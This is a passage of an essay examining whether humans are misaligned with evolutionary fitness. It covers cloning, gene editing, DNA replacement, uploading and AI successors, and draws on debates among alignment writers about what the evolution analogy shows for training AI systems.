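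In principle, the same person could supply both the egg and the sperm. The child would get all its genes from one parent and so count as two ordinary children, as a clone would. Unlike a clone, it would inherit some of the parent's alleles twice and others not at all. This is extreme inbreeding, so if the parent carries one copy of a mutation that is fatal in two copies, a quarter of such children would die of it. Cloning avoids this because a clone has the same combination of alleles that has already kept one person alive.

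### Revulsion at a world of copies

TekhneMakre lists several signs that people aren't trying to maximise their genetic fitness. One is feeling "revulsion, not desire" at the thought of humanity consisting only of TekhneMakre's own copies. A maximiser of relative share should want that future, because one person's alleles would make up the whole gene pool. A maximiser of lineage survival would be more worried, since one disease could kill everybody, and a population all of one sex could reproduce only in laboratories.

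No ancestor could have been cloned, so selection could not have given people a desire for copies of themselves, or a disgust at them. The revulsion must come from feelings that evolved for other reasons. One possible source is love for other people. If everyone were a copy of TekhneMakre, TekhneMakre's friends and family would be gone, along with everybody else's work and company. Anyone who loves other people would hate this future, whatever they felt about cloning.

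This explains the revulsion in a way that supports TekhneMakre. Someone who cared only about gene copies would regret losing friends only as far as they were useful for making more. People who are horrified at the idea of swapping everyone they love for the highest possible fitness are reporting that they care more about something else. They may still care somewhat about spreading their genes, because the scenario sets that against nearly everything else they value.

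A fairer test would be a single clone whom a willing couple brings up, without burdening the original or displacing anyone. Genetically, the clone would count as much as two children. Many people would still refuse, but some of them would have good reasons unrelated to their genes, such as the number of cloned monkeys that died. If cloning became as safe as IVF, refusing would be better evidence that people are not fitness maximisers.

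Some people already pay around $50,000 to clone a dog, which does not increase their genetic fitness. They want the dog back, or something close to it, and a person who wanted to clone a dead child would probably have the same motive.

Identical twins are the nearest thing to clones that our ancestors had. They occur in about one in 250 births, and an identical twin's children carry as many of a person's genes as that person's own children do. A maximiser with an identical twin would therefore value the twin's children exactly as much as its own. Nancy Segal and colleagues found in 2007 that identical twins felt closer to their twin's children than non-identical twins did, as Hamilton's theory predicts. But parents who are twins still distinguish between their own children and their twin's. Identical twins may have been too rare for selection to produce a closer match to the theory.

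TekhneMakre also takes people's revulsion at Genghis Khan as some evidence of what they really care about. This evidence is weaker, because a man who fathers hundreds of children by conquest increases his share of the gene pool at other people's expense, so a population of fitness maximisers would detest him too. Revulsion at copies of oneself is harder to explain this way, because the person who feels it would gain from the copies.

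Cannell counts only outcomes and would dismiss all these feelings, while TekhneMakre treats "stated and felt intentions" as evidence about what people intend. TekhneMakre is right, although people can more easily misjudge their feelings about an imaginary world of clones than about something they could really do. The eggs that women have left in storage are better evidence, because the women could have used them.

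## DNA replacement, uploading and post-biological futures

Sperm donation, surrogacy and cloning all produce children who grow from DNA, but some participants in the alignment debate expect people to give DNA up once they have something better. If people then got everything they wanted while their genetic fitness fell to zero, human desires and fitness would have diverged completely. Whether a particular future fits this description depends on how much of the genetic inheritance disappears and which part of it counts towards fitness.

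### Edited genes

Doctors have begun to edit patients' DNA. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby called KJ Muldoon, who couldn't clear ammonia from his blood, by correcting a mutation in his liver cells. Because the treatment targeted his liver, any children he has could still inherit the mutation. A fitness maximiser would welcome this kind of editing, since a child who might have died can now grow up and have children.

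Editing an embryo also changes what its descendants inherit, but altering one gene out of about 20,000 barely reduces the parents' inclusive fitness. A far more extensive edit could replace all the alleles that an embryo got from its father with other people's. This would take only about 3 million changes, because people's DNA is so similar. The child would then add nothing to the father's inclusive fitness, even though 99.9% of the DNA letters he passed on would remain.

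A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* lists gene editing alongside uploading as something that might seem fine to us but would be terrible for existing human genes. Gene editing would be terrible for the relative share of the alleles that clinics replace, but it would hardly change the total that Cannell counts.

Another participant in the debate would rather have his own children than adopt, but would accept extensive genetic editing that made them cleverer, stronger and healthier. He wants them to look a bit like their parents and to feel like his, but doesn't mind which genes achieve that.

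### Replacing all of a child's DNA

In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that swaps all the DNA in a person's cells for different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and keeps them healthy for much longer, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some parents to refuse it at first, but think it would become ubiquitous once it was cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children, families and fun, and don't care about propagating DNA.

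The argument works only if the treatment also replaces the DNA in eggs and sperm. If it spared those cells, a parent who cared only about inclusive fitness would accept it too, because a healthier child could have more children and would pass on the usual genes. The only loss would be about 20 grams of DNA in the rest of the child's body. If the treatment replaced the DNA in eggs and sperm, the grandchildren would inherit the new machinery instead of the family's alleles, so a maximiser would refuse, or at least store some of the child's eggs or sperm first.

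The new machinery might also keep the genetic sequence or discard it. In 2012 Vitor Pinheiro, Philipp Holliger and colleagues showed that enzymes could copy information from DNA into artificial relatives of DNA, called XNAs, and back again. A child whose genome was rewritten in XNA could still carry a grandmother's allele for red hair. If the machinery discarded the sequence and ran the cells another way, the allele would be gone even if the child's hair stayed red.

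### What an upload inherits

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) asks whether you would protest if your children were going to "transition to silicon". He expects most parents would not think this destroyed almost everything of value, and would still love children who had given up their genomes.

Nobody can upload a human mind in 2026. In 2024, researchers published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a computer model that correctly predicted neurons that respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. In 2025, another project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring map leaves out much of what each neuron does.

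The fly model contains no fly genome. The researchers built it from electron microscope images of brain slices, which show how neurons connect but not their DNA sequence. A human upload made the same way would have no genome either.

An upload might still carry some genetic information. One test is whether the scan would have differed if the person had carried a different allele. An allele that affects only how someone digests milk would not change the scan, so the upload holds no information about it. An allele that makes people slightly more anxious might leave some trace in the brain, but so would a frightening childhood, and nobody could reliably infer the allele from the trace.

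One participant who would be willing to upload argues that the upload would have to include something equivalent to his genes, because neurons use genes throughout life. He is partly right, because neurons must switch genes on to form long-term memories, and an upload that could learn would need to imitate that effect. But programmers could give every upload the same imitation. His upload would then remember things as well as he did, without preserving the alleles that distinguished him from other people.

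Storing the genome as well would be easy. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes ten bytes to describe, a scan fills a million gigabytes, and a 1.5-gigabyte genome file would add less than a thousandth of a per cent. But as with the reference genome from Buffalo, the file's sequence would not affect how often anyone copied it. Alleles could compete again only if uploads lived in a simulation detailed enough for simulated children to grow from simulated genomes.

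### Successors with no human ancestors

The last step away from DNA would be for people to build artificial intelligences that replace them. One participant claims that building an AI successor would count for far more in evolutionary terms than fathering a thousand children, because evolution favours creatures that cause other creatures to exist, whether or not the two share any code.

Counting AI successors as offspring stretches the concept of reproduction too far. A watchmaker causes watches to exist, but an allele that made people good at watchmaking would not become more common each time a carrier finished a watch. Nor would an allele that made people build AI successors become more common with each one built, and if the successors replaced everyone, it would disappear along with all other human alleles.

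The table scores each future on the assumption that everybody ends up in it. "Gene copies" means copies that count towards inclusive fitness.

| Future | Gene copies | Lineage survival | DNA molecules | Genetic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few edited genes | Nearly unchanged, as almost all alleles pass on | Yes, through ordinary births | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| All of a parent's alleles swapped for other people's | Zero, as the child is like a stranger's | Yes | High, as 99.9% of the letters remain | High, for the same reason |
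| DNA rewritten in another molecule | Unchanged, if a gene needn't be DNA | Yes, if treated people have children | Zero | Unchanged |
| DNA replaced and its sequence discarded | Zero | Yes, if treated people have children | Zero | Zero |
| Uploads made from brain scans | Zero | Only if an upload counts as a living descendant | Zero | Close to zero |
| Uploads with genome files | Zero, as the alleles no longer compete | The same | Zero | High, but the sequences have no effect |
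| AI successors | Zero | No, as nobody is descended from a human | Zero | Zero |

### Byrnes's endless list of rules

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the past can't tell us which of these scores is the right one. He compares evolution to *reinforcement learning*, a method of training software by rewarding it for some outcomes and not others. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he says that the history of evolution is exactly what we would see if an algorithm had rewarded genes for the number of their future copies in:

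- DNA molecules in the physical world;
- DNA molecules in the physical world or in accurate simulations;
- DNA molecules or anything else that works like them, whatever it is made of.

Byrnes says there are infinitely many more such rules. He later added a very broad one, which rewards things of any kind for continuing to exist and multiplying.

All these rules have given the same result for humans so far, because every person has had a body containing DNA. They would give different results for a future population consisting of, for example, 1 billion people whose cells use XNA, 5 billion uploads in simulations that include their DNA, and 20 billion uploads without genomes.

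| What the rule counts | Score today | Score in that future |
|---|---|---|
| People with physical DNA | 8.3 billion | 0 |
| People with physical or simulated DNA | 8.3 billion | 5 billion |
| People with DNA or anything that works like it | 8.3 billion | 6 billion |
| People of any kind | 8.3 billion | 26 billion |

This future is a complete failure by the first rule and three times as good as the present by the last. Byrnes thinks it's pointless to search the list for the true essence of natural selection, and better to ask which rule most resembles the way programmers will train a powerful AI. His answer is that none is similar enough for us to learn much from the comparison, except that a trained system can end up failing by the standard used to train it.

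Alex Turner, another AI researcher, made a similar point in 2022 in reply to Soares. He called it an *identifiability* problem, which in statistics means that two different explanations predict exactly the same data. Ancestral history fits a rule about genomes and a rule about information equally well, so more history of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Turner also asked why Soares mentions genomes at all, since Soares grants that evolution did not select for them in particular.

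One response is that parents' answers to Soares's question can show what they want even if nobody can say which rule is correct. A parent who accepts the replacement treatment without asking whether it keeps the genetic sequence is pursuing neither DNA nor genetic information. If the same parent would be just as happy with an upload, most of the other rules on Byrnes's list don't describe what that parent wants either.

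Past evolution also provides a little more evidence than Byrnes and Turner allow. Influenza viruses and HIV have RNA genomes, and natural selection acts on them too, which is why flu vaccines need regular updating. A rule that rewards only DNA therefore fits the history of animals but not of life as a whole. If some ancient animal had used XNA, selection would have acted on its genes in the same way. This is a good reason to prefer the rule that rewards anything that works like DNA.

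That rule counts XNA children and simulated genomes towards fitness, but not uploads made from brain scans alone. Only the broadest rule in the table counts those uploads. The hardest disagreement is therefore about whether fitness requires anything that works like a gene.

### Does only the information matter?

Cannell answers that question in the comments on his post. He thinks it's obvious that the information in DNA matters and the physical medium doesn't. He expects a posthuman civilisation to run vast numbers of simulations of its ancestors, which would preserve and multiply that information.

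Simulations of past people might well not contain copies of their DNA. A simulation of ancient Sumer could show people talking, farming and having babies without working out the DNA sequence in anybody's cells. If a simulated scientist examined a cell, the computer could fill in a plausible sequence then. The genomes of nearly all ancient people are also lost, so the programmers would have to invent them, and an invented sequence isn't descended from anyone's DNA.

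A commenter on the post agreed that a successful posthuman world would probably devote a lot of resources to simulating people at play, in love or in danger, but those are things that humans enjoy. The commenter argued that to succeed by evolution's standard, the future would have to be full of programs striving to make as many copies of themselves as possible. If "DNA" becomes too broad a term, almost any future counts as a success. Cannell replied that simulations of ancestors would naturally be full of such striving. That is doubtful, because most human ancestors wanted food, sex and healthy children, and few can have wanted to make as many copies of themselves as possible.

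Cannell accepts that people are misaligned with fitness if it is measured narrowly, as copies in literal DNA molecules. He told TekhneMakre that by this measure he is "somewhat misaligned", though not completely, since he was about to have a child. He hopes that people will eventually part ways with their genes, because the alternative is to keep multiplying forever. TekhneMakre answered that this hope is itself the misalignment. Cannell replied that he only wants to leave biological evolution, and that other kinds of evolution will continue afterwards.

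He is probably right that they will. If some uploads like copying themselves and others don't, the ones that do will soon be the majority. But his claim that humans score 10,000 times as high as an ape species relied on counting copies of human genes. He can't use that count to defend a future without those genes, so he has to change the measure as history goes along, which means it will never show a failure when people abandon what it used to count.

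Katja Grace suggests an even broader view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, in which natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stick in the mind and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humans may be doing astonishingly well by that standard, because they have a fair chance of spreading across galaxies and lasting a very long time, though they could still wipe themselves out.

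Her commenters objected. Gwern called the idea group selection under another name, and pointed out that the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next, contains no term for total existence. The equation divides each individual's fitness by the population's average, so population size cancels out. Another commenter observed that surviving and colonising the galaxy would help with almost any goal, so it is no surprise that people want to. A third pointed out that if lasting is the goal, every process is aligned with it, because all processes eventually lead to a cold, dead universe, which will last longer than anything else.

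The last objection is the most damaging. Grace's standard doesn't distinguish a galaxy full of human families from one full of machines that replaced them, and the debate is about that difference. The standard does exclude some outcomes, such as a species destroying itself next century.

### Counting culture as well as genes

Several participants want to add culture to the measure of fitness. One says that human fitness is meaningless without *memes*, Dawkins's word for the ideas and habits that people copy from each other. He points out that the family tree of human populations closely matches the family tree of languages, which suggests that genes and culture have travelled together. Another says he tries to maximise his genetic and cultural fitness at the same time. When asked which he would choose, he leaned towards culture but saw no clear way to separate the two.

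Genes and ideas often separate on their own. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, forbade sex. They spread their ideas only by converting people and taking in other people's children, and only a handful of Shakers are left. Isaac Newton had no children, but hundreds of millions of people have learned his laws of motion.

Combining the two kinds of success in one score requires an exchange rate. Suppose each person who takes up your ideas is worth w children. A childless teacher who has influenced 1,000 pupils scores 1,000w, and a sperm donor with 100 children scores 100, so the teacher scores higher only if w is above 0.1. No fact about evolution determines w, so anyone who dislikes the result can choose a different w.

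Cultural fitness would also need an equivalent of relatedness. Parents in London who teach their child English would add little to their cultural fitness, because the child would have learned it anyway, just as passing on an allele that everyone carries doesn't change the allele's frequency. Only unusual ideas would count for much, and most parents have few of them to pass on.

Culture affects which genes spread. An allele that lets adults digest milk became common among people who kept cattle, because they had milk to drink. Inclusive fitness already includes this effect, since carriers of the allele had more surviving children. Culture was part of the environment that gave the allele its advantage, so there is no need to count it again.

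If fitness included culture as well as genes, uploading would score much higher, because an upload would keep its language, beliefs and skills. AI successors would also score higher, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But people still wouldn't be fitness maximisers. Someone who wanted to spread their ideas as far as possible would promote them tirelessly, and most people make little effort to do this, just as few men try to spread their genes by donating sperm.

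### Would parents accept children without DNA?

Some people doubt that anyone cares about genes as such. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If evolution grinds to a halt we move on* (2008) says that evolution is about changing gene frequencies and that "Nobody truly cares about that." People care about what particular genes do, such as causing illness or health. One participant felt close to being a fitness maximiser and identified strongly with her bloodline, but even she said that her mediocre eyesight wasn't part of it.

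One father who replied to Soares disagrees, saying he obviously does care whether his children have genomes. He dislikes genetic engineering and doesn't believe uploading is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction by arguing that humanity has adopted every technology that gave people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without pregnancy. That is too strong, since many countries forbid editing embryos and some parents refuse vaccines that would protect their children. About 84% of the world's children get a first dose of measles vaccine, though many of the others miss it for lack of access. If the replacement treatment reached the same proportion of people, 1.3 billion people would still have DNA.

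Attitudes to milder genetic changes vary with their purpose. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans approved of changing an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease it would have at birth, but only 19% approved of doing so to make the baby more intelligent. The imagined treatment is closer to the first use because it prevents disease, but it changes far more than one gene.

Some parents have already given up a little of their genetic contribution for a child's health. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after *mitochondrial donation*, which moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg so that the child avoids a disease carried in the mother's mitochondria. The child gets 37 genes from the donor. These mothers could also have avoided the disease by using the donor's own egg, so they evidently wanted a child with their nuclear DNA, or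 one who took after them.

Saskia Hendriks and colleagues reported in 2017 that nearly all the patients they surveyed at fertility clinics preferred genetic parenthood to the alternatives. In a 2019 study, Hendriks and colleagues asked patients with severe infertility to choose between hypothetical treatments that differed in safety, success rate, cost and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The genetic link made no detectable difference to which treatment they chose. People may want a genetic link when everything else is equal but still give it up for a healthier child or a better chance of having a child.

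Neither study can show whether parents would accept the replacement treatment, because a child from a donor differs from a genetic child in many ways, including looks, family history and how neighbours react, while a treated child would differ only in its DNA. Someone who refuses a donor because they want a child with their mother's smile would have no reason to refuse the treatment, since it doesn't change the child's looks. Researchers could separate the desire for resemblance from the desire to pass on DNA by offering people a choice between a child who resembles them but has no DNA and a child who carries their DNA but resembles a stranger.

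The treatment would also be for children whose parents already love them. In 1994 a clinic in Cannes sent two newborn girls home with the wrong mothers. The families discovered the mistake about ten years later, and each kept the girl it had raised. One case proves little, but it fits Soares's guess that parents would still love a child whose DNA had been replaced. I think Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about most parents but too confident that the holdouts would eventually disappear.

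### Are intentions evidence?

Cannell won't count any of this against humanity, because he doesn't accept forecasts as evidence. In the comments on his post, he takes as his model *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that tries every possible computer program as an explanation of the data so far. It revises its beliefs in response to new data but not to its own forecasts.

A commenter countered that if you built an AI and your instruments showed it was plotting to kill you, that would be strong evidence of danger even though you were still alive. Cannell agreed that observing an AI's mental state provides valid evidence, but said he objected to predicting a murder and then treating the prediction as data. The commenter answered that we can also observe people saying they will drop their biological bodies at the first opportunity.

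Cannell accepts the first case and so has little reason to reject the second. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre reports "actively hoping and plotting" to end the era in which DNA copies increase. That intention already exists, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because the era hasn't ended yet.

Intentions are better evidence about what people want than about what will happen. Women in many rich countries have fewer children than they planned when young, so even sincere plans about ordinary life often fail. Few people who would like to live for centuries have paid to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival. Cannell adds that the opinions of people in 1900 would have been a poor guide to 2023.

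The sample is also small and unusual. One commenter said that nearly everyone whose opinion he knew wanted to transcend biological life or end it, but admitted that these people might represent those involved in AI better than people in general. TekhneMakre's evidence therefore supports a strong claim about some people today and a weaker one about most people, but it gives little basis for predicting how many humans will have DNA in a thousand years.

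### Where total divergence is true, false or undefined

If fitness is measured by counting DNA molecules, divergence is total when everyone replaces their DNA or uploads and nobody keeps any cells. If it is measured as inclusive fitness, divergence is total when nothing that works like a gene survives. Divergence is not total if fitness is measured by genetic information and people rewrite their genomes in XNA or keep them on file, or if it is measured by lineage survival and people whose DNA was replaced go on having children.

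Lineage survival can't be judged for uploads until somebody decides whether a copy of a person's mind counts as that person's living descendant. Once the human gene pool is empty, an allele's relative share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, but its total number of copies is still well defined, at zero.

Many of these verdicts change if a few people stay behind. One participant thinks it implausible that everyone would upload, since some couldn't afford it and others wouldn't want to, just as some peoples still have no contact with the modern world. If 99.9% of people uploaded, 8.3 million would remain, enough for Cannell to call the outcome at least a partial success. If they grew by 1% a year, they would reach 8.3 billion in about 700 years. Measured by relative share, the gene pool would belong entirely to the people who stayed, including any relatives of the uploads.

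Uploading need not lower a person's fitness. If a woman uploads at eighty, her grandchildren still carry her genes, and as an upload she could work for centuries to support their descendants. A fitness maximiser might therefore be among the first to upload, as long as it had left enough eggs, sperm or relatives behind.
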